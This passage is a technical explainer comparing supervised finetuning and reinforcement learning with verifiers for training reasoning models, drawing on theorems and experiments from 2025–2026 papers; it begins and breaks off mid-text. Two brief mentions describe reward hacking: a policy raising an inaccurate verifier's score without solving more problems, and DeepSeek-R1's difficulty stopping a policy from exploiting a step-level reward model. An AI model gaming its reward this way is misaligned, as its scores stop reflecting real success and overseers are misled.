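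$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The equivalence theorem assumes that optimisation is exact and that policies and reward models are equally expressive, so that every reward model is the log-probability of some policy. Under these assumptions, both routes end at the same policy. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that fits the pairs best, then $\log \hat\pi$ is the reward model that fits them best. The second stage maximises expected reward plus entropy, which gives a policy proportional to $e^{r}$. When $r = \log \hat\pi$, that policy is $\hat\pi$.

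For example, suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time. The reward model then scores A higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the second stage turns this difference into odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. Fitting the policy directly gives the same odds.

The finetuning method SPIN trains a model to prefer an expert's solution over the model's own attempt, without checking whether the attempt is correct. In the linear version of SPIN, the expected update is provably identical to the SFT update. The model's attempts add only a policy gradient term that gives every attempt the same reward, and this term averages to zero. So the attempts don't help here unless something distinguishes the good ones from the bad ones.

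### Simple verifiers and complicated generators

In practice, the two routes perform differently. Swamy and colleagues compared them on a summarisation task with Pythia, a family of open models. Both routes used the same starting model, the same preference data and DPO as the optimiser. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

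They attribute the lead to a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good output is easier to learn than producing one. Their example is a maze, where a verifier only has to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction at every square. Similarly, a language model's token probabilities must account for everything that might follow each token, while a reward model can judge the finished text.

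Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The first stage should therefore find a fairly simple reward model, and the second stage searches only among policies that do well under it, whereas direct fitting has to search among all policies. The equivalence theorem doesn't account for this difference because it matches each reward model with a policy regardless of how hard each is to learn.

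Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely changed the win rate, which counts against the explanation that extra samples simply made optimisation easier. The second stage also improved on DPO when all the preference data came from one policy, so data from many different policies can't be the only reason for its advantage. As for the gap itself, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at choosing among summaries as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Reward models restricted to the form of a policy, a sum of token log-probabilities, predicted held-out preferences less accurately than reward models that scored the whole summary.

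The most direct tests removed the gap on purpose:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, writing a summary is hardly more complicated than judging one. The gain from the second stage fell to about one point at most.
- **Matching a reference summary.** Here the true reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. To compute it, a verifier would need to contain the reference summary for every prompt, and a policy with that information could simply print the reference. The second stage gave no gain, although another round of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

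The hypothesis predicted both results, which is decent evidence for it. However, two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement, and a reward model that has learned ROUGE-L badly will give poor feedback regardless of the policy's complexity. All of these experiments used summarisation and DPO, with three training runs per result.

Both routes used the same preference labels, so a lack of information does not explain why the direct route did worse. This leaves open whether an algorithm could gain a similar advantage when it has only correct solutions and no labels.

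### A simple rule and a complicated expert

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that correct demonstrations can be enough, at least in theory. Earlier analyses of imitation, such as the one by Foster and colleagues, assume that the expert's policy belongs to a limited set. For written mathematics, such a policy would have to describe the expert's choice of method, wording and even punctuation. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for correctness belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal{R}$. The expert can choose among the correct answers in any way.

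Suppose each question is a new story about nine people sharing cookies, and the learner must give a number of cookies from 1 to 900 that they can share equally. The correct answers are the 100 multiples of 9. The expert likes round numbers and always gives answers such as 90, 180 or 450, so every demonstration fits both of the learner's candidate rules, "multiple of 9" and "multiple of 10".

One way to copy the expert is to assume that the expert chooses evenly among all the answers the rule allows, and then pick the rule that makes the demonstrations most probable. The wrong rule allows only the 90 multiples of 10, so each demonstration has probability 1/90 under it and 1/100 under the right rule. After 50 demonstrations, the wrong rule makes the data 194 times as probable as the right one does, and this ratio grows with more demonstrations. The copier therefore answers with random multiples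 of 10, only one in nine of which is correct.

Another copier might assume nothing about the expert's habits and use a separate set of probabilities for every story. It can reproduce the expert's answers to the stories in the training data. But its answers to new stories don't affect the likelihood, so it might answer 10 to all of them and always be wrong.

A learner that reasons about the rules can answer 90, which is correct under both, without identifying which rule is true.

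Joshi and colleagues prove that both kinds of copying can fail, with accuracy arbitrarily close to zero, even when there are only two candidate rules. This doesn't mean that SFT usually fails, since a neural network might well learn the expert's preference for multiples of 90 and use it on new stories. But the theorems show that maximising likelihood doesn't guarantee this when the rule is the only thing we know to be simple.

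### Learning from correct answers without feedback

With many candidate rules, there may be no answer that satisfies all of them. The algorithm from Joshi and colleagues gives every rule a weight of 1 and then goes through the training questions one at a time:

1. Give the answer for which the rules that accept it have the largest total weight.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
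3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, however many questions there are, even though nobody tells it whether its own answers were correct. The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at $|\mathcal{R}|$. The learner chose the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight, so those rules weigh at least as much as the rules that accept the expert's answer. The weight removed in step 2 is therefore at least the weight added in step 3, and the total never rises. The true rule always accepts the expert's answer, so it is never removed, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes, its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed $|\mathcal{R}|$.

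With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling in step 3, the algorithm would be a simple majority vote among the surviving rules, which can make almost 500,000 mistakes. If the learner may give three answers and only one needs to be correct, a variant of the algorithm lowers the limit to 9.

To answer new questions, the learner picks a random point in the training sequence and uses the weights from that point. After $m$ demonstrations, its average error is at most

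$$\frac{\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|}{m}$$

which is about 2% for a million rules and 1,000 demonstrations. This requires an optimal expert, meaning one whose answers always earn the highest possible reward. If the expert's average reward is lower than the best possible by $\Delta$, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}$$

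### Does this contradict the bound on imitation?

This learner is verifier-free under Setlur and colleagues' definition because, although it considers possible verifiers, it gets only the expert's answers and no labels on its own attempts. Setlur and colleagues prove that every verifier-free method has a worst-case shortfall of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, while Joshi and colleagues' bound for optimal experts shrinks like $1/m$. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the expert and about what is simple.

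**An expert can be correct without being optimal.** The expert in the two-route example always solves the problem, so $\Delta$ is zero if only correctness counts. Under the bi-level reward with a budget of 1,000 tokens, however, the expert's average reward is 485, while the fast route gets 800. Dividing by 1,000 puts these rewards on the 0-to-1 scale that Joshi and colleagues use, so $\Delta$ is 0.315 if the fast route is the best one available.

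The square-root term now matters. With two candidate rewards and constants omitted, it is about 47 tokens after 100 demonstrations and 23 after 400, so it halves when the data quadruples, as in the lower bound from Setlur and colleagues. In general, if the expert wastes a fixed fraction of the budget, multiplying the bound by $H$ to convert it back to tokens gives order $H/\sqrt{n}$.

For an expert who always takes the fastest route, the same conversion gives order $H/n$. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because such an expert has no heterogeneity.

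**The two results depend on different things being simple.** The lower bound takes the worst case over a family of $2^k$ experts, where $k$ can be as large as a quarter of the number of problems. With 10,000 problems, there could be $2^{2{,}500}$ experts. If there were as many candidate rewards, $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ would be 2,500, and the guarantee from Joshi and colleagues would be uninformative until there were several thousand demonstrations. Their result is strongest when a single simple rule covers many problems. Such a rule may be enough to check whether an answer is correct, but identifying the shortest solution method could require separate knowledge about each problem.

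**The learner would need far too much computation.** This limits the practical value of the result, but it doesn't reconcile the theorems, because the lower bound applies to verifier-free methods with unlimited computation. For a reward model with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ is at most $32N$, so the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to $N$. The algorithm, however, stores a weight for every possible setting of those parameters. Ten parameters already allow $2^{320}$ settings, or about $10^{96}$. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could run in practice, but leave open how well they would work for language models. The verifier-based algorithm in Setlur and colleagues' theorem is impractical for the same reason.

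### A cheap correction to SFT

Two models that give the demonstrated solution the same probability have the same SFT loss, even if one spreads the remaining probability over other correct solutions and the other over wrong ones. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) proposes a correction that developers can add to ordinary SFT.

In their counterexample, every question has three possible answers, and the first two are correct. The expert gives each correct answer half the time. A policy that matches the expert assigns each demonstration a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 0.69. Each of the other policies favours one correct answer per question, giving it a probability of 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. If every question appears only once in the training data, one of these policies favours the demonstrated answer every time. Its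 loss is only 0.47, so SFT selects it, even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

Dhanakshirur and colleagues therefore add an entropy penalty at each token of a solution of length $T$:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the counterexample, the expert's policy has an entropy of 0.69 and the faulty one 0.90. The expert's policy has the lower penalised loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.08.

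They finetuned two Qwen2.5 models that had already had instruction training. The models trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems, 1,000 MATH problems or 300 short Python tasks from a collection called MBPP. Each model then gave its most probable answer to every test problem:

| Benchmark | Model size | Plain SFT | Best result with the penalty | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 8 |
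| MBPP | 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 1 |
| MATH | 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 4 |

These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they use the $\lambda$ that scored best on the test problems. But every penalty tested on these benchmarks beat plain SFT.

A control experiment supports their explanation. When they removed the reasoning from the GSM8K solutions and trained the model to give only the final number, each problem had just one correct output, so the penalty should have had little to correct. Accuracy was 11.2% without the penalty. No setting reliably improved it, and the strongest penalty halved it.

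The theory behind the correction is further from practice. The guarantee applies to a penalty that approaches a count of every output to which the model gives any probability. Versions closer to that count worked worse, and one reduced GSM8K accuracy from 47.2% to 18.8% on a smaller test set. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can choose the expert's policy. In the example with nine people, the copier that assumes even choices has no policy that matches the expert's habit. The penalty would push it further towards the wrong rule, because 90 possible answers give a lower entropy than 100.

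Dhanakshirur and colleagues also leave out an important baseline, the models' scores before this finetuning. SFT on a small dataset can make an instruction-trained model worse, so the penalty may help partly by limiting this damage rather than by teaching the model more about correctness. They tested only single answers, so it isn't clear whether a model with less varied answers would still benefit from sampling many attempts.

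### Information or a better algorithm?

What demonstrations lack depends on how we measure success. They contain enough information to answer new questions well if only correctness counts, the expert is always correct, and the rule is simple, but we lack a practical algorithm that makes full use of them. The entropy penalty may recover some of the lost performance, but nobody has shown that it comes close to the theoretical learner.

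If some correct solutions are better than others and the expert mixes them, the demonstrations can also lack information about which are better, and a better algorithm can't supply it. A solution's length is visible in the trace, but other differences in quality may not be visible without a reward.

Adding more correct demonstrations also can't rule out a rule that accepts every answer. In the cookie example, a rule that accepts every number from 1 to 900 fits all the demonstrations. The learner can still answer 90, but it can't tell whether someone else's answer of 100 is wrong. Just one attempt that answered 100 and was labeled 0 would rule out both this rule and "multiple of 10". Demonstrations can therefore be enough to train a policy that answers correctly but not enough to train a verifier.

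## How large is the saving in experiments?

The bounds on imitation and verification leave out constants, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many tokens or training examples a verifier will save. Setlur and colleagues measured the saving on an artificial task, on competition mathematics, and in a comparison with s1, the model trained on about 1,000 reasoning traces. On the mathematics problems, using a verifier gave the same benefit as using eight times as many tokens at inference or six times as much training data. Results from controlled studies in 2026 are more mixed, and imitation performs better in several of them.

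### A hidden sequence

In the artificial task, the prompt is five numbers between 1 and 10. A hidden rule doubles each number and adds 5, and a response is correct if it contains the five resulting numbers consecutively and in order. For the prompt 3, 1, 7, 2, 6, the response must contain 11, 7, 19, 9, 17. With a budget of 10 tokens, a response that opens with this sequence gets the maximum bi-level reward of 6. One that makes a false start and completes the sequence at token 8 gets 3.

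In this task, Setlur and colleagues could set the base model's heterogeneity directly. They wrote several simple policies. Some nearly always finish a sequence they begin, while others often stop partway and start again. They then finetuned GPT2-xl, a small and fairly old language model, on 200,000 responses from a mixture of these policies.

For SFT, they sampled from this base model until they had a correct response to each of $n$ prompts, and trained on those responses. For reinforcement learning, they trained another copy of GPT2-xl to predict when a response solves the problem, and used its predictions as the reward. Finding that point takes about $\log H$ checks per response, so they labelled only $n/\log H$ responses. With $n = 1{,}024$ and a budget of 64 tokens, the verifier would learn from about 170 labelled responses, while SFT would get 1,024 correct ones. (This accounting ignores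 the checks needed to find the correct responses for SFT.)

With $n$ fixed at 1,024, SFT fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew. Reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert until the budget became large, then declined slightly. A comparison run with the true reward showed that the verifier's mistakes were the main cause of this decline. With the token budget fixed at 64, both methods improved with more data, but reinforcement learning improved faster.

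SFT performed better when the base model had low heterogeneity. The base model's responses were then similar to one another, and the verifier was accurate on them but inaccurate on the responses that the policy moved towards during training. The policy could therefore raise its predicted reward without solving more problems (reward hacking).

### Eight times the tokens, six times the data

For the mathematics experiments, Setlur and colleagues used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, which they had already finetuned on MATH. The verifier-free method was SFT on stitched traces, each made by joining a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one, all sampled from the base model. In one example, a farmer has 15 cows and three times as many chickens. The trace contains a solution that gives 30, followed by a fresh attempt that gives 45. Training on such traces taught the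 model to revise its answers. At test time it revised until it ran out of tokens, and the final answer was the most common one among its revisions.

The verifier-based method was best-of-N, with as many attempts as the budget allowed. Its verifier was a model of the same size as the policy, trained on 0/1 labels.

The experiments varied the token budget from 512 to 8,192 and the number of training examples from 4,096 to 65,536. With 16,384 examples, best-of-N needed about an eighth of the tokens that SFT needed for the same accuracy. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it needed about a sixth of the training data.

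The budget includes only the tokens that the policy generates, but the verifier also has to read them. Since the two models are the same size, reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating one. Including the verifier's reading would reduce the eightfold saving to about fourfold.

The sixfold saving in data is far smaller than the theorem, taken literally, would suggest. Ignoring constants, imitation needs the square of the number of examples that a method with verification needs, so the ratio should be in the thousands. But the theorem describes the worst case, and imitation evidently needed far fewer examples than that on these problems. Setlur and colleagues also report that the gap in accuracy grew faster than linearly in $\log H$ when they increased budget and data together. This is consistent with growth like $\sqrt{H}$, but also with much slower growth, such as $H^{0.1}$.

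It's also unclear how much of the saving comes from verification. Best-of-N makes independent attempts, while the SFT model revises one attempt after another. The SFT model's training traces also consist mostly of wrong solutions, so if the loss covers the whole trace, as it does in ordinary SFT, training on the farmer's problem raises the probability of answering 30 as well as 45. Both methods needed labels, because someone had to know which solutions were wrong before stitching them into traces. The experiment is therefore a better comparison of two ways to use labels than of having labels and not having them.

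### The comparison with s1

s1 learned from traces written by one of Google's Gemini models, so its demonstrations didn't come from its own base model. Its developers lengthen its reasoning at test time by adding the word "Wait" when it is about to stop, a technique called budget forcing. Setlur and colleagues compared this with best-of-N at equal token budgets. Each attempt in best-of-N had 512 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, and 1,024 tokens on the AIME. With 8,192 tokens to spend on an AIME problem, for example, best-of-N could make eight short attempts.

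Best-of-N did better than s1 with budget forcing across the budgets tested. This shows that choosing among samples with a verifier can be a better use of extra tokens than extending one trace, at least for a model like s1. It is weaker evidence about finetuning, because budget forcing is only one way to use a distilled model, and a verifier could also choose among several of s1's traces.

### When the base model's attempts are too similar

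Setlur and colleagues also sorted the MATH problems by heterogeneity, with a budget of 1,024 tokens. SFT beat best-of-N on the problems with low heterogeneity and lost on those with high heterogeneity. Most problems were towards the high end, so best-of-N won on average.

A problem can have low heterogeneity because the base model always solves it in about the same number of tokens, or because it never solves it. In the first case, choosing among attempts can help little, and a verifier's mistakes can only do harm. In the second, there is no correct attempt to choose.

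Their estimate of anti-concentration, with $c$ at about a quarter of the model's accuracy, comes from counting the correct traces whose reward exceeds the theory's threshold. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.71 standard deviations above the average reward. About a quarter of the correct traces exceeded it, both on problems that the base model solved more than 30% of the time and on harder ones. For a problem with 30% accuracy, that is 7.5% of all attempts. However, the theorem requires enough attempts above the threshold on every problem, while this measurement pools many problems. A single problem that the model very rarely solves would bring the theorem's $c$ close to zero.

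In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on three small models, one each from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They found that the result depends on the token budget divided by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a correct solution. If that average were 500 tokens, their results for a Llama model on GSM8K imply that almost no attempts would meet the threshold with a budget below 400. The share of attempts meeting it would peak at around 600, and rewards would vary most at 750 to 900. When they trained models with GRPO, accuracy rose sharply once the budget passed the average and levelled off at about one and a half times the average.

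Their theory also predicts that imitation does worst when the budget is close to the average, because the correct solutions then range from short, lucky ones to ones that barely fit the budget. They didn't train any models with SFT, so this prediction remains untested.

### What the 2025 experiments leave open

These results don't include reinforcement learning on real mathematics problems. Setlur and colleagues used best-of-N instead because training with large token budgets required too much compute, and they argue that best-of-N resembles the first step of reinforcement learning. But best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so it can't show what happens over hundreds of updates.

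In their own training runs, the SFT demonstrations came from the base model. This matches the theory, but it rules out learning from a stronger model, which is the main attraction of imitation in practice. The language models were also from early 2025 or earlier. Later studies fill some of these gaps by training newer models with SFT and reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problem.

### Learning which strategy to use

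Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, built a task that resembles the choice between a direct route and a detour. Each problem is a chain of additions and multiplications, with only the remainder after division by 11 kept at each step. An evaluation problem gives the starting number and asks for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number. A forward solution works through the steps in order, and a backward solution undoes them from the end. Either strategy can solve either type of problem, but forward solutions are much easier for evaluation and backward ones for inversion.

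They finetuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five steps. The solutions were all forward, all backward, or a random mixture. They then trained each model with GRPO and 0/1 labels on problems with six to nine steps. Accuracy on new problems of that length was:

| Solutions used for SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
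| backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| mixture | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained on the mixture had learned to pick a strategy at random, as in its demonstrations. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it learned to match the strategy to the type of problem. Filtering the demonstrations for correctness would not have taught it this, because a forward solution to an inversion problem is still correct.

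The other two models didn't learn their missing strategy from labels. The forward-only model solved about 11% of inversion problems both before and after reinforcement learning. Similarly, practice on problems that chain several sub-problems helped only if the SFT data contained short chains.

This is good evidence that labels can separate strategies that imitation leaves mixed together. But we can't infer from it how much better labels are than more demonstrations, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues used the longer problems only for reinforcement learning, not for SFT. When they ran reinforcement learning on problems with two to five steps instead, the mixture model reached 60.0% on the longer problems.

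Sagtani and Garg, who found almost no gain from reinforcement learning after SFT, asked a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters to diagnose faults in the training runs of other models. A program awarded partial credit. On the hard test set, the average scores were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.309 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 |
| SFT only | 0.828 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 |

The SFT model could still improve, but its remaining mistakes were mostly consistent across attempts. On 95 of the 160 tasks it had not fully solved, its three attempts received identical scores. GRPO gets no signal from a mistake that every attempt in a group repeats. Sagtani and Garg suggest that reinforcement learning would add more if the remaining errors varied between attempts. The mixture model in *Select and Improve* fits this suggestion well, since it chose its strategy at random. But Sagtani and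 Garg ran GRPO for only 60 steps, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran it for at least 500, so the length of training could also explain part of the difference.

### The demonstrations decide the comparison

Two studies trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, and reached opposite conclusions about which method is better. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeReason*, gave SFT and reinforcement learning exactly the same problems, and SFT won on every benchmark. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the methods on what it describes as the same budget, and reinforcement learning won on most benchmarks. Their results on MATH500 show where the disagreement comes from:

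| Study | Demonstrations for SFT | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where and What to Reward?* | 5,000 from OpenR1-Math | 65.8% | 79.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | answers to WebInstruct-Verified | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | answers to Webscale-RL | 87.5% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning reached about 80% every time, while the results for SFT were more than 20 points apart. In *Where and What to Reward?*, SFT lowered the model's score, which was 71.6% before training. The studies differed in details of training and testing, but the demonstrations probably account for much of the spread in SFT results. The measured gap between the two methods therefore depends heavily on who wrote the demonstrations.

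Hu and colleagues used solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which they call a moderate teacher because it is no larger than the student. But its developer had already finetuned it, so its solutions could pass on skills that the student would otherwise have had to discover from 0/1 labels. SFT and reinforcement learning therefore used different information about the same problems.

The best results usually came from using both methods. Hu and colleagues used SFT on easier problems and then reinforcement learning on harder ones. This averaged 43.8% on four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 41.8% for SFT alone and 37.6% for reinforcement learning alone. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 50 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT could produce most of the gain. The whole procedure took a little over half as much computation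 as LUFFY, a method that mixes demonstrations into reinforcement learning.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared SFT on correct proofs with reinforcement learning on synthetic logic problems, using an equal training budget. SFT reached 97.3% on new problems of the same kind and reinforcement learning reached 90.3%, but only reinforcement learning improved the model's results on other reasoning benchmarks. Runs with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, brought essentially no improvement on either kind of test, so the gains from reinforcement learning came from the correctness labels.

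On verified code, where a program has to come with a machine-checked proof, reinforcement learning beat SFT even on the task itself. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward reached 75.2% on repairing proof annotations and 71.0% on writing code. SFT on the benchmark's own reference proofs left the model below its untrained level on both. The model was tested on fixing failed attempts over several rounds, which finished proofs don't demonstrate.

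The closest match to the theory about detours comes from *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), which trains small models to reason through a sequence of images. In models with 130 million parameters, reinforcement learning beat SFT on optimal demonstrations in all six tasks, scoring 84.6% against 39.0% on word problems. On tasks that combine several kinds of input or output, it also taught the models to skip detours in their initial demonstrations. On arithmetic expressions, however, the models learned to take more and smaller steps, which led to fewer errors, so correctness labels can also favour a longer route.

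### Does imitation catch up with enough data?

Reinforcement learning normally uses many attempts per problem, while SFT often uses one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem. This raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve other reasoning benchmarks.

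SFT with one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other benchmarks. They then gave SFT more data:

- With about 39,000 solutions, the number of correct attempts that GRPO had seen, it came close to reinforcement learning on the other benchmarks.
- With about 138,000 solutions, the total number of attempts, it was as good or better. About 98,000 of these had wrong final answers.

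Surprisingly, imitating so many wrong attempts helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that these attempts still contain useful steps, and they found that larger datasets included more of the rarer solution methods. If this explains the improvement, the original gap was partly due to a lack of variety in the demonstrations.

Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, one of their SFT models scored 1.1%, while the model trained with GRPO scored 45.7%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model probably didn't state its answers in the format the scoring program expected. This benchmark alone adds 3.7 points to the difference between the two models' averages over twelve benchmarks. Training length also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer from mathematics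 to other subjects with a short SFT run, but found a different outcome with longer training.

With SFT alone, Hou and colleagues' best mixture of solutions did better than reinforcement learning on the other benchmarks. But 90% of those solutions came from the model they had already trained with GRPO, and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, reinforcement learning averaged 42.5. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B alone averaged 39.7, while the best mixture again matched reinforcement learning, with 42.6. In these experiments, SFT caught up with reinforcement learning by imitating a model that had already been improved using correctness labels.

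## When is one correctness label per attempt too little to learn from?

If a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, chance of containing at least one success. In the other groups, every attempt scores 0, so GRPO gets no signal. The policy therefore generates about 100 attempts for each group that updates it.

We can also measure how much information the labels carry. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a 0/1 label carries on average

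$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information:

| Success rate | Bits per label | Groups of eight with both correct and wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99.2% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information, but 99% of the labels are failures, which carry only 0.014 bits each. Labels on problems that the policy solves 99% of the time are just as uninformative on average, because the formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$.

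Developers often avoid problems that the model rarely solves. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 16 responses to each multimodal training problem and discarding the problem if all 16 were wrong. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time would be discarded 85% of the time. This filter saves computation, but it also removes the problems the model could learn the most from.

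### Bits per token

The labels look even sparser per token when attempts are long. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that during most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information, because the preceding text already makes the token fairly predictable. A 10,000-token reasoning trace that ends in a 0/1 label gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long agent task takes about a million tokens, which lowers the limit to a millionth of a bit per token. These limits assume a 50% success rate. At 1%, they would be about 12 times lower.

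The number of bits received is a poor measure of useful learning. Ord points out that it is only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty online comment carries many bits that hardly anyone needs, as do an expert's habits in a worked solution.

The *DeepSeek-R1* run without SFT also shows that labels carrying little information can raise accuracy a lot. Its 5.3 million labels contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes, yet accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose about fivefold. Pretraining had presumably supplied most of the mathematics, so the labels only had to reinforce the better ways of using it.

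Ord explains such successes with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, which spread to other tasks less than skills from pretraining do. There is some evidence against it. For instance, the model that Hou and colleagues trained with GRPO on mathematics alone also improved on other reasoning benchmarks.

### What the base model has to know already

Correctness labels can only reinforce correct attempts that the policy produces. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) works out how the number of labels needed depends on the base model. In its setting, a response has $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options, and every prompt has exactly one correct response. The reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise.

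Let $\alpha$ be the base model's chance of producing the correct response. For prompts with at least this chance, a version of policy gradient reduces the error to $\varepsilon$ with a number of labels of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly the correct token can be separated from the alternatives. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bracket is 120 when $\alpha$ is 1%, and about a million when $\alpha$ is one in a million. The $1/\alpha$ term is there because the learner needs about that many attempts to see one success.

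If the base model does no better than guessing, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, so the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Guessing a six-digit code, for example, can take a million tries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe such prompts as outside the base model's support.

These prompts also limit average performance. Suppose the base model can only guess on 10% of prompts. To bring its average error well below 10%, training has to make progress on those prompts, which can take exponentially many labels. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no other algorithm using the same base model and kind of label can avoid this in the worst case. A better pretraining algorithm doesn't help in the worst case either, because if the pretraining data is too small to reach a given error rate directly, the pretrained model can be left guessing on that share of prompts.

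### Scoring each step

The barrier disappears in this setting if a checker can judge unfinished responses. The learner tries tokens for the first position until the checker accepts one, keeps it, and moves to the next. A six-digit code then takes at most 60 tries, ten per digit. In general, the factor $k^N$ becomes $N \cdot k$, and the base model only needs a reasonable chance of choosing the next token correctly after a correct beginning.

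Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on synthetic data with 32 kinds of prompt and responses of 128 tokens, each chosen from 32 options. On four of the 32 kinds, the base model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion. After training on about four million attempts with one label per response, the success rate on all four was zero. Training with a label for every token raised their average success rate. For a model that only guesses, labeling every token reduces the theory's factor from $32^{128}$, a number with 193 digits, to 4,096.

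This is a simplified picture of a language model, in which training adjusts only a final linear layer and the step checker never makes a mistake. It also allows only one correct response, which makes the barrier look higher than it is for ordinary mathematics, where any trace that ends in the right number counts. Good step labels are also hard to get. *DeepSeek-R1* lists a step-level reward model among its unsuccessful attempts, because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

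With real models, the success of reinforcement learning does seem to depend on the starting model. In early experiments for *DeepSeek-R1*, base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, though their responses grew longer and more repetitive. The team concluded that reinforcement learning needs a large base model. Yet the same paper reports success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. What a model already knows may therefore matter more than its size.

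Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its pretrained version on MATH500, using 64 attempts per problem. The finetuned model did better on most of the range, but both models failed all 64 attempts on some problems. This fits the theory, though 64 attempts are too few to distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. A model that succeeds on one in 1,000 attempts would fail all 64 about 94% of the time.

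### A teacher that scores every token

Another model can provide feedback even when every attempt fails. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores the student's own attempts token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a write-up by an AI company, describes the procedure:

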